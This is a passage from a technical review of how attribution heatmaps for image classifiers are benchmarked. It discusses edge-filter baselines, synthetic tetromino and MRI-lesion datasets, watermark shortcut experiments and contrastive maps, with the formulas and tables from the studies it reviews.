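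*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) re-examined methods that locate objects using networks trained only on class labels. With equal tuning, the newer methods brought no real improvement over class activation mapping, the 2016 forerunner of Grad-CAM. A Gaussian blob in the middle of the frame, a baseline that ignores both the model and the image, also located a large share of the objects.

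The usual scoring rule helps explain the blob's success. A predicted box counts as a hit if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover (intersection over union), is at least 0.5. A centred box with the frame's proportions and half its area therefore scores a hit on every centred object of those proportions that fills at least a quarter of the frame.

### Tetrominoes on three backgrounds

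Neither group knew exactly which pixels carried the information about the label. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated images for which they did know. Each image has 64 by 64 grey pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. There are four problems:

- **Linear:** a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative:** the same two positions, but the shape weakens the background pattern instead of adding to it.
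- **Rigid:** a T or an L anywhere in the image, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR:** both shapes in every image. The class depends on whether they have the same sign (both added to the background or both subtracted from it) or opposite signs.

The background is white noise, noise smoothed with a Gaussian 10 pixels wide, or a greyscale photograph from ImageNet. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels alike, so the pixels beside a shape help a network to subtract the background underneath it, which makes them suppressors. Except in the multiplicative problem, each image is a weighted sum,

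$$x = \alpha \cdot \text{shape} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{background}$$

Clark and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each combination of problem and background so that the networks reached at least 80% accuracy on average.

The study trained a logistic regression (for the linear problem only), a fully connected network and a small convolutional network. It compared sixteen attribution methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP, LIME and several versions of SHAP. The four baselines were a Sobel filter, a Laplace filter, random noise and the image itself.

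Their two main measures compare the absolute attribution scores $s$ with the set $F^+$ of marked pixels:

$$\text{EMD score} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{OT}(s, F^+)}{\delta_{\max}}, \qquad \text{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F^+} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

The first score uses the earth mover's distance (EMD). It treats the map as a pile of sand that must be moved until it covers the marked region evenly. $\mathrm{OT}$ is the smallest possible average distance that a grain travels, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the longest distance in the image, about 89 pixels here. The second score, importance mass accuracy, is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the region. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for benchmarks of this kind, also uses the EMD score and notes that a score of 1 requires perfect and even coverage.

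These scales are easy to misread. If the target is a small spot in the centre, a uniform map still gets an EMD score of 0.73, because its attribution has to move about 24.5 pixels on average. The IMA of a uniform map is the region's share of the image. Ignoring the slight blur around the shapes, this is 12.5% in the linear problem, where both positions count as marked, and 1.6% in the rigid problem, which uses thinner shapes.

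### Where the Laplace filter wins

On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the rigid and XOR problems. In the rigid problem, it scored best for the fully connected network and nearly best for the convolutional one. Clark and colleagues could not name a best attribution method overall because the results varied so much between problems and networks.

The difference in blur explains much of the filter's success. The shapes' edges are blurred by 1.5 pixels and the background by 10. For patterns of equal strength, the Sobel response is roughly inversely proportional to the blur, and the Laplace response to its square. Sobel therefore responds about 7 times as strongly to the shape as to the background, and Laplace about 44 times. This advantage disappears on the other backgrounds, since white noise changes abruptly at every pixel and photographs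 are full of edges.

The shapes in the rigid problem are also unusually strong. On smoothed backgrounds, the networks needed an $\alpha$ of only 0.02 for the linear problem but 0.375 for the rigid one, so the ratio of shape to background was about thirty times as high. Clark and colleagues therefore say that readers may take the rigid results "with a pinch of salt". Strength can't fully explain Laplace's success, though, because it also did very well in the XOR problem, where $\alpha$ was 0.1.

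The result also depends on the measure. Clark and colleagues computed precision, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that lie in the marked region, where $k$ is the region's size. By that measure, most methods beat the baselines in most combinations. Their conclusion that popular methods often fail to outperform edge filters rests mainly on the other two measures.

Gjølbye and colleagues reran three of the problems on white and smoothed noise with their own method, PatternLocal. They found the edge filters competitive only in the rigid problem with a smoothed background, where PatternLocal did much better than the other attribution methods but at best matched the filters. They tuned the adjustable methods on images with known answers, which someone auditing a real classifier doesn't have.

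### How far one method's score can move

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, tested several methods on an earlier 8 by 8 pixel version of the images. The study has no edge filter, but it does include a random map. The table gives the share of each map's score that falls on the shape, for white-noise backgrounds and a very small convolutional network:

| Problem | Random map | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
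|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6.2% | 30.0% | 36.5% | 22.6% | 9.7% |
| Multiplicative | 6.3% | 16.7% | 6.2% | 22.2% | 2.3% |
| Rigid | 6.3% | 34.8% | 78.4% | 33.6% | 10.1% |

Integrated Gradients is far ahead in the rigid problem and no better than chance in the multiplicative one. According to Katakam, it fails there because the shape multiplies the background, so the slope at each of the shape's pixels depends on the random background value at that pixel. Grad-CAM does badly because its grid has only 3 by 3 cells. The XOR results are harder to interpret because some of the reported overlaps are negative, which is impossible for an ordinary intersection over union. This may be because the benchmark codes subtracted shapes with negative numbers.

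Katakam also tried using the average squared gradient over the training set as the map for every image. In the multiplicative problem, this map placed 33.1% of its score on the shape, more than any method in the table, because the shapes always appear in the same places. In the rigid problem, where they move around, the figure was only 7.4%. Like the centre blob, this map shows how much a method can score by position alone.

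### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, used MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults as a more realistic background. They added three to five artificial lesions to each slice. The lesions resemble white matter hyperintensities, small abnormal spots that are common in ageing brains. The lesions in each slice are either all round or all irregular, and the network has to classify the slice by their shape.

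Oliveira and colleagues used two pre-trained versions of VGG-16. One was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the other to distinguish men's brains from women's in slices without lesions. They fine-tuned each version on the lesion task to five different depths, from one block of convolutional layers to the whole network. All but the least fine-tuned networks exceeded 90% accuracy.

They scored the maps by precision on 2,371 slices that all the networks classified correctly. The comparison maps came from a Sobel filter, a Laplace filter and an untrained VGG-16 with 50% accuracy. The untrained network serves the same purpose as in the randomisation tests.

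Pre-training on ImageNet gave more accurate classifiers but often worse maps. When only one or two blocks were fine-tuned, the maps were worse for every attribution method. Among networks of similar accuracy, those pre-trained on MRI slices consistently had better maps. Deconvolution was affected most. On networks pre-trained with ImageNet, it produced a regular grid roughly in the shape of the brain. The amount of image structure in a map therefore depends on what the network learned earlier as well as on the attribution method. Even for accurate networks, individual maps ranged from very good to very poor.

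Gjølbye and colleagues later used the same kind of images, at 128 by 128 pixels, with a smaller convolutional network. Their averages allow a direct comparison with the filters. They report errors, which the table converts into scores, so higher is better:

| Map | EMD score | Share of score inside lesions (IMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.899 | 10.6% |
| GradientSHAP | 0.898 | 10.2% |
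| DeepLIFT | 0.897 | 10.3% |
| Gradient | 0.876 | 6.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.876 | 6.7% |
| Laplace filter | 0.869 | 4.4% |
| Sobel filter | 0.863 | 5.0% |
| PatternLocal | 0.834 | 3.1% |
| LIME | 0.829 | 2.9% |

The top three methods put about twice as much of their score inside the lesions as the filters did, but about nine tenths of their score still fell outside. The gradient and guided backpropagation were only slightly ahead of the filters. On EMD, their lead over Laplace was 0.007, while the standard deviation across images was about 0.02. The two measures also rank the filters differently.

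PatternLocal and LIME did worse than both filters, which fits poorly with the paper's statement that the filters' advantage does not carry over to complex backgrounds. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that the two methods did worse because they assign many weak scores across the image. When they kept only patches scoring above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best EMD and the filters got worse. The strongest scores of the gradient-based methods were in the right place only about half the time. Keeping only the strongest scores is a reasonable way to read a heatmap, but it changes which method does best.

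### What a win over an edge filter means

A map that beats Sobel or Laplace may still do no better than another baseline that ignores the model. In white noise, for example, an edge filter responds everywhere, but averaging each 8 by 8 block would reduce the noise to an eighth of its strength and could make a faint tetromino visible without any model. The artificial lesions are paler than the tissue around them, so a salience model might find many of them. *XAI-TRIS* and the MRI benchmark include no salience model. Adding Itti-Koch or the intensity-contrast model would make it considerably more informative when an attribution map beats the baselines.

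When an attribution method loses to an edge filter, the result is also ambiguous, because the network may use only some of the features that the benchmark marks as correct. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, the designers of such benchmarks mark the features that they know, by construction, are statistically associated with the target.

In the brain scans, for example, all the lesions in a slice are of the same type, so a network could classify the slice from a single lesion. If there are four equally large lesions, a map that marks exactly the one the network used has an IMA of 1, but its precision could be as low as 25%, because only a quarter of the lesion pixels have a reason to rank high. In the linear tetromino problem, a network could look only at the top-left corner and infer an L whenever the T is missing. If the positions of the T and the L are 40 pixels apart, half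 of a faithful map's score has to move 40 pixels, which gives an EMD score of about 0.78, close to what a uniform map gets for a small central target.

IMA largely avoids this problem but has the opposite weakness of giving a perfect score to a map whose only bright pixel lies anywhere inside the region. It also penalises a map for showing that the network uses a suppressor. The XOR problem is a better test in one respect, because no network can solve it from one shape alone.

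The measures do not seem to favour edge filters by design. Clark and colleagues compared four idealised maps on small images and found that the one marking only the shape's outline had the lowest EMD score. An edge filter produces roughly this kind of map, so the Laplace filter won despite a disadvantage in the scoring.

The measure a study uses to rank attribution methods can matter as much as the region it marks. Katakam also trained a larger network to decide whether metal or rubber objects dominate a computer-generated scene. The highest point of the Integrated Gradients map lay on an object in 29% of images, the best of any method and well above the random map's 16%. Yet its overlap with the objects was 0.109, below the random map's 0.130. SmoothGrad had the best overlap, 0.179, but its highest point lay on an object in only 11% of images.

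Computing an overlap also requires a threshold that separates highlighted pixels from the rest. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compares seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions, and LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3 but first at 0.7. Aksoy proposes averaging over all thresholds, which removes one arbitrary choice. XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, has the highest average, 0.184. But skin lesions often stand out from the skin around them, and the comparison has no model-blind baseline, such as an edge filter or a salience model, so it can't show how much of that overlap required the classifier.

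### Scoring maps for following edges

Some studies treat resemblance to image edges as a point in a map's favour. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, propose a variant of Integrated Gradients that replaces the fixed reference image with one computed for each input by a generative model. Among their measures is an Edge Alignment Score:

$$\mathrm{EAS} = \frac{\sum_p s_p\,e_p}{\sum_p s_p}$$

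Here $e_p$ is the photograph's edge strength at pixel $p$, and $s_p$ is how sharply the attribution map changes there. The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. The score is the average edge strength where the map changes, and the results table marks higher values as better.

For a photograph with edges of strength 1 at a tenth of its pixels and none elsewhere, a map of pure noise would score about 0.1, and the photograph itself, used as a map, would score 1. A faithful map could score close to zero if the network relied on a shadow with no sharp border. Maps therefore score higher for following the image's edges, the same property that makes an edge filter a useful baseline.

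Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that EAS measures visual alignment, not causal relevance. They also report deletion tests, which work like the patch-replacement test of Binder and colleagues. Another measure penalises changes in the map where the photograph is flat, so a completely uniform map would get a perfect score. They note that smooth maps can score well on it without being faithful.

Edge alignment can still help describe a map, for instance by distinguishing crisp maps from speckled ones. It could also be a warning in a randomisation test if the score stayed about the same after scrambling.

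## Experiments that keep the image and change what the model has learned

Suppose two networks receive the same photograph of a heron beside a yellow sign. One was trained on pictures in which such signs usually appeared with herons, and the other on pictures in which they did not. The photograph's image salience and the output of any edge filter are the same for both networks, so any difference between the two attribution maps must come from the networks or from random noise in the method. A variant also keeps the network the same and changes only the class the map is computed for, for instance from "heron" to "egret".

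Randomisation tests also keep the image the same, but they compare a trained network with one that has learned nothing useful. An auditor usually needs to tell apart two networks that both work but may rely on different features. Matching maps are harder to interpret than differing ones, because both networks may use the same feature. These experiments therefore need separate evidence from the networks' outputs to show what each one uses.

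### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built the BAM dataset to test attribution methods. They cut objects such as dogs, birds and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into scenes such as bedrooms, corn fields and bamboo forests. There are ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each pairing. One network learned to name the object, and another with the same architecture learned to name the scene.

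Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the objects carry no information about the scene. Yang and Kim also checked what the networks used. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, while the object network's did not drop.

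The main measure is the model contrast score (MCS). Yang and Kim drop negative attributions, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, and average it over the object's pixels in all correctly classified images. If $G$ is that average, then

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(\text{object network}) - G(\text{scene network})$$

If the object's pixels have an average attribution of 0.5 for the object network and 0.2 for the scene network, the MCS is 0.3. An edge filter has an MCS of zero because it produces the same map for both networks.

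Two further measures keep the network fixed and change the image. The input dependence rate (IDR), which uses the scene network, is the share of images in which the object's area has a lower average score when it contains the object than when it contains the original scene. Random areas give about 50%. The input independence rate (IIR) uses a pasted dog that an optimisation procedure adjusts until it hardly affects the network's outputs, although it still looks like a dog. In one example, the outputs moved by 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9. The IIR is the share of images in which this patch changes the average score of its area by less than 10%.

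Grad-CAM had the highest MCS of the methods that produce maps, followed by SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on the other two measures. In over 80% of the images, most of the other methods gave the ineffective dog much higher scores than the scene it covered. Yang and Kim attribute this partly to multiplying by pixel values, as Integrated Gradients and gradient times input do.

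They also trained ten scene networks that differed only in how many of the ten scenes contained a dog. The bamboo forest always contained one. When dogs appeared in one to six of the scenes, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 points. When they appeared in seven or more, removing it changed accuracy by at most 2 points. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this pattern closely. Guided backpropagation's scores barely changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible in all its maps.

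The plain gradient had a low MCS, so noise may explain part of its high IIR, though not its high IDR. A map of pure noise would have an MCS of about zero and an IDR of about 50%, but its IIR would be close to 100% because the average of thousands of noisy pixels hardly changes when the picture does.

The IIR can also penalise a faithful map. If one half of the dog patch raises an output by 3 and the other half lowers it by 3, the patch leaves the output unchanged even though the network uses both halves. Because Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, a correct map would highlight the first half and count as a failure. The MCS avoids this problem and is the most useful of the three for separating the network's contribution from the image's.

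### One watermark, three training histories

A well-known 2019 result encouraged people to use attribution maps to find shortcuts. In a task that separated pictures of horses from pictures of cars, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one class than the other. In February 2026, Clark and colleagues tested whether the highlighting depended on the shortcut at all.

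They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a pale, translucent logo with text, placed near the top of the picture. They trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the data:

- **Class-linked:** the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Balanced:** it is on half of each.
- **None:** no photograph has it.

Each version had 25 networks, from five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives their average accuracy as an AUC, which here is the chance that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat:

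| Training data | Tested on class-linked | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks in the first row learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. They had the best score when the watermark was correlated with dogs, and their score fell 13 points when it wasn't. The balanced networks scored about the same on all three test sets.

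For the maps, Clark and colleagues made two versions of each of 1,440 test photographs, one with the watermark and one without. They applied deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates SHAP scores from gradients) and two versions of LRP. LRP-ε is the basic rule with a small stabilising term, and LRP-αβ gives extra weight to positive contributions. The model-blind baselines were a Laplace filter and the photograph itself. Their measure is the relative importance of the watermark (RIW):

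$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average absolute score of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average absolute score of all pixels}}$$

The watermark covers 12% of the picture, so an RIW of 2 means that it receives 24% of the total score. These are the averages for cat photographs with the watermark in place:

| Map | Class-linked training | Balanced training | Never saw the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
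| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Photograph itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, the same area had an RIW between 0.97 and 1.24. All five methods therefore highlighted the watermark, whatever the network had learned about it. For the balanced networks, most values were close to those from the Laplace filter, which uses no network.

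Clark and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark explained 45% (deconvolution) to 67% (LRP-ε). The difference between class-linked and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied between photographs.

The second figure would be low even for a good method, because half of the test photographs have no watermark to highlight. If a method gave an RIW of 2 for class-linked networks on watermarked photographs, and an RIW of 1 in every other case, training would explain a third of the variation, the watermark's presence another third, and the combination of the two the rest. The 2–3% should therefore be compared with about 33%, or less once photographs vary for other reasons, which is still a large shortfall. The class-linked networks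 had the higher RIW under every method, and with LRP-αβ the watermark raised the RIW by about 40% more than in the balanced networks. But an auditor normally has one network and no balanced network to compare it with, and can't tell from an RIW of 1.9 alone which kind of training produced it.

### Pixel values or salience?

Clark and colleagues claim in their title that feature salience drives the explanations. They use "salience" for both high brightness and strong local contrast, and their next experiment separates the two. They repeated the study with the colour coding inverted, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures look identical, the Laplace filter gives the same absolute values, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before.

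With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area in all three settings. With Integrated Gradients, it did so for the class-linked and balanced networks but made no visible difference for the others. Only deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present, as the Laplace filter does.

The watermark's image salience was the same under both codings, so it can't explain why three of the five methods changed direction. The numbers used to store the colours can explain the change, because these three methods multiply by the pixel value or do something close to it. Edges and contrast remain a plausible explanation for the results of deconvolution and LRP-αβ.

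In a second study, Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and varied the lightness of the whole image. They stored each photograph as hue, lightness and saturation, and adjusted the lightness to a standard distribution. In the class-linked version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the class-linked version relied heavily on lightness. Their AUC was 96.8% on class-linked data and 64.3% on the balanced set.

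The measure this time was the share of a map's importance that went to the lightness channel. For four of the five methods, that share was higher for brightened pictures and lower for darkened ones, whatever the network had learned. Brightening a whole picture doesn't make any part of it stand out, so this too looks like an effect of pixel values.

Deconvolution was the exception. Its scores did not depend on lightness in the balanced networks or in those trained without the manipulation. In the class-linked networks, the lightness channel scored slightly higher for both darkened and brightened pictures, as it should if the method reflects the learned association. The theory of deconvolution gives little reason to expect this result, and in the watermark study the method distinguished class-linked from balanced training no better than the others did.

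### How much the watermark affected the outputs

Clark and colleagues conclude that importance depends mostly on low-level properties of the test image and is largely independent of the model. The second half of that claim is too strong for their data. With Integrated Gradients, adding the watermark to a cat photograph raised the RIW by 0.69 for the balanced networks. Keeping the watermarked photograph but replacing a balanced network with one trained without the watermark raised it by 0.72. The model-blind baselines can't produce the second change, since they give the same value for every network. Clark and colleagues accept that learned information and novelty may each contribute.

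The high scores from the networks that had never seen a watermark may also be partly faithful. Their AUC fell from 89.8% to 87.1% when watermarks appeared on half of each class, and to 84.7% when most were on dogs. The watermark must have changed some outputs, so it is correct for a map of these networks to give it some importance. The larger loss on the second test set suggests that the watermark pushed outputs towards "cat" on average, because a push towards "dog" would have helped there.

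It is harder to say how much importance would be correct. An AUC depends only on how the photographs rank against each other, so it can hide changes that affect them all alike or that cancel out. The direct check is to run a network on both versions of a photograph and record

$$\Delta f = f(x_{\text{with watermark}}) - f(x_{\text{without watermark}})$$

If the RIW followed the size of $\Delta f$ across photographs and networks, the maps would be more faithful than the paper suggests, but if it stayed near 1.7 where $\Delta f$ was close to zero, the case against them would be much stronger. The pairs of photographs needed to check this existed, but the paper reports accuracy for whole test sets, not the change in individual outputs. Even then, $\Delta f$ would be zero for a network that used the watermark to correct the pixels underneath perfectly, because its output would not change.

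The use of absolute values is another weakness. Suppose the four pixels of a tiny watermark score +2, +2, +2 and +2 in one network and +2, −2, +2 and −2 in another. The watermark adds 8 to the "dog" score in the first network and nothing in the second, but the average absolute score is 2 in both. In a class-linked network, the watermark should move the output consistently towards one class, so the signs may have held some of the evidence of the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues had already found that, for Integrated Gradients, signed scores responded to scrambling much more than absolute ones. The criticism still applies fully to heatmaps that show absolute values.

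The study did not test the plain gradient, occlusion, or Grad-CAM, which did best on BAM. Occlusion would have measured something close to $\Delta f$ directly. The networks were also small, with three convolutional layers. The study gives good reason to distrust a highlighted watermark as evidence of a shortcut when the map comes from one of the five methods it tested, but it doesn't establish the same for attribution in general.

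Clark and colleagues suspect that the same coincidence explains why some maps in medicine look convincing, since brain lesions and cancerous cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue. Checking this would require lesions that are equally visible but differ in whether the network uses them.

### One network, two questions

Contrastive attribution avoids the need to train a second network. An auditor computes the same network's maps for two classes and subtracts one from the other, which cancels whatever the maps share.

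Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, started from the observation that LRP maps for a network's top three classes looked almost identical, and that even a map for ten randomly chosen classes looked much the same. They used the positive-only rule in most layers, so the later proof by Sixt and colleagues would predict this. Pixels on salient edges always scored highly. Gu and colleagues noticed, however, that the pixels that really distinguished a class scored higher in its own map than in the maps for other classes. Their method computes one map $R$ for the class and a second map $R_{\text{other}}$ for everything else, with the same total score, and keeps the positive part of the difference:

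$$R_{\text{contrast}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{other}})$$

Suppose a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant. The "zebra" map gives 6 to a bright edge in the background, 5 to the zebra and 2 to the elephant, while the map for all other labels gives them 6, 2 and 5. Contrastive LRP subtracts the second map from the first and sets negative results to 0, which leaves 3 for the zebra and 0 for the edge and the elephant. In the published examples, ordinary LRP highlights both animals for either label, and the contrastive version highlights only the animal that matches the label.

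The measured improvement depended on the network. Gu and colleagues covered a 9-by-9 patch at the highest point of each map and recorded how much the score for the correct class fell, averaged over 50,000 photographs:

| Where the patch goes | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| LRP | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Contrastive LRP (two versions) | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.38, 0.39 |
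| Guided backpropagation | 0.18 | 0.45 |

In AlexNet, an older network, contrast improved LRP by more than a quarter. In VGG-16, it improved LRP by about 5% at most, and guided backpropagation did better although its maps barely depend on the class. The test isn't ideal for contrastive maps because it measures only one class's score. Covering a feature that supports every class also lowers that score, even if the choice between classes stays the same.

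### Why the map for a single class can mislead

Most classifiers first compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then convert the logits $y_1, y_2, \dots$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{y_t}}{\sum_s e^{y_s}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that this amount can be any function of the image, so the logits' gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting the network's predictions. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) concludes that two networks can behave identically around an image and still have very different maps if the maps explain logits. Maps that explain probabilities would be the same for both networks.

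A conspicuous object can also enter a map for a reason unrelated to pixel values or modified backward rules. If the yellow sign raises the logits for heron, egret and duck equally, it changes neither the label nor the probabilities, but it will still appear in the "heron" map. Whether the network "uses" the sign therefore depends on whether the output in question is the logit or the probability.

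*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows that the problem exists even with two classes. In a linear classifier with two outputs, only the difference between the two sets of weights affects the decision, so neither output's map is enough to explain the decision on its own. This may matter for the watermark study, whose networks had separate outputs for "cat" and "dog". If each map explained a single logit, it could include a response to the watermark that both outputs shared. Subtracting one signed map from the other would have removed that shared response.

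With more than two classes, there are several ways to choose what to subtract. One is the average of all the other classes' maps, and another is the map for the strongest rival. Wang and Wang propose a weighted average in which likelier rivals count for more:

$$\phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\,\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

where $\phi^s$ is the ordinary map for class $s$. For gradient maps, this is the same as explaining the probability instead of the logit, apart from a constant factor:

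$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i} = p_t(1-p_t)\left[\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

An auditor can therefore get the weighted contrast from a single backward pass. As an example, suppose a network gives the heron photograph probabilities of 60% for heron, 30% for egret and 10% for duck. The weights for egret and duck are then 0.75 and 0.25. With made-up slopes for three parts of the photograph, the result is:

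| Part of the image | Heron map | Egret map | Duck map | Weighted contrast for heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow sign | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Long bill | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Grey plumage | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The sign dominates the ordinary map and disappears from the contrast. The plumage, which separates herons from white egrets, moves to the top.

Wang and Wang tested whether the contrast identifies evidence that matters for the decision. They used fine-tuned networks and photographs for which the second most likely class had a probability above 10%. For each of the top two classes, they blurred everything except the parts with positive scores, or everything except those with negative scores. They then recorded how the two classes divided the probability between them. These are the runner-up's average shares for bird photographs, using Grad-CAM without its final ReLU:

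| What stays sharp | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 29% | 29% |
| Parts that score as evidence for the runner-up | 41% | 78% |
| Parts that score as evidence against it | 42% | 14% |

With the ordinary map, the pixels marked as evidence against the runner-up raised its share as much as those marked as evidence for it. With the contrastive map, the evidence for the runner-up raised its share and the evidence against it lowered it. Results were similar on four other datasets, of aircraft, food, flowers and cars, and with two other ways of hiding the pixels.

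Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the bird experiment in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025). The runner-up's share rose from 29% to 46% with the positive parts of the ordinary map, and to 76% with those of the contrastive map. They found an error in the published equations for a separate experiment, and their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the originals, but the main results held. They also adapted the method to vision transformers.

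In both papers, the ordinary maps for the top two classes look alike, while the contrastive maps look almost like negatives of each other. This reversal is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because when two classes hold nearly all the probability, the contrast for one is the contrast for the other with the sign reversed, whatever features the network uses. The blurring results are a better reason to trust the method.

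### What subtraction loses

Contrastive maps leave out evidence that the classes share, even if the network depends on it. In the heron example, the long bill has a slope of 3 in the ordinary map but only 0.75 in the contrastive one, because it also supports egret. If the probability of duck fell to zero, the bill would vanish from the map, even though it would still be the reason the network had rejected duck. This fits Wang and Wang's finding that ordinary maps are better at locating the object and contrastive maps are better at showing what separates the classes.

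The result also depends on which rival classes are subtracted. Subtracting only the strongest rival discards all information about the third class. Subtracting the plain average of 199 other bird species leaves the map almost unchanged, because the other species' positive and negative scores mostly cancel. Gu and colleagues found that even their contrastive maps were similar for similar classes.

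Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that people often want a comparative answer, such as why a photograph shows a husky and not a shih-tzu, and that benchmarks should test for it. One of their tests uses a map of what favours the second most likely class over the first. They black out the map's highest-scoring pixels in the image in steps and measure how far the two classes' probabilities move apart. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 22.6 and Integrated Gradients 13.5. Iterated Integrated Attributions, a newer method that combines several layers of the network, scored 25.1.

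Scores were much lower for questions about one class against all its related classes, such as a sports car against other cars. Elisha and colleagues suggest that related classes are hard to separate because they share low-level and mid-level features. Part of the gap comes from the formula, which averages the rise in probability over the whole group. If the sports car class loses 0.5 in probability and ten related classes gain it equally, the average rise is only 0.05. The tables also don't include an edge filter for comparison, so they don't show how much of each score required the network.

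Subtraction removes only the image structure that both maps contain in equal amounts. With gradient times input, the contrast between two classes in a linear model is

$$(w_i^t - w_i^s)\,x_i$$

Subtracting one class's map from another's removes the shared part of the weights, but the pixel value remains, so the result still depends on the colour coding. Subtraction also makes random noise worse, because the difference between two independent noisy maps has twice the noise variance of either map. If guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for the two classes, subtraction leaves little to display.

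The method also requires maps with both positive and negative scores. FullGrad, another attribution method, includes a step that takes absolute values, so Eriksson and colleagues had to remove it. The resulting maps were negative everywhere and became usable only after rescaling.

### When a network does rely on generic image properties

Low-level content in a map was a reason to doubt the method in the watermark study, but it can also accurately reflect what a network learned. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures look to people. They used 1,367 pictures that 25 people had rated separately for authenticity and quality. The two ratings correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity well by tracking quality alone.

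They took six networks already trained on other tasks, froze them, and trained only a small output stage on top of each. To see what the predictions contained beyond quality, they computed the partial correlation between predicted and actual authenticity with rated quality held constant:

| Network | Correlation with authenticity | After controlling for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 |
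| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

Both VGG networks predicted authenticity better than EfficientNetB3, but almost all of their success came from what authenticity shares with quality. A faithful attribution map for either network would therefore highlight cues to an image's general quality. An auditor who expected cues to authenticity might reject that map as an artefact of the attribution method, although the problem would be what the network had learned.

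The maps did not reveal this. Across ten training runs, Grad-CAM maps from the same VGG network had an average correlation of 0.99, as high as for any architecture in the study. Freezing the networks explains some of that stability, because the grids that Grad-CAM adds up were identical in every run and only their weights could change.

Maps from different architectures agreed much less. Correlations between Grad-CAM maps were mostly low to moderate. For a method that masks patches of the picture, they were close to zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. The pictures were the same for every network, so a method that only copied image structure should have produced more agreement. Some of the disagreement may be noise, and some may reflect real differences in what the networks used. The study can't separate the two, because it did not establish which parts of each picture affected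 people's ratings.

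## Comparisons with human gaze

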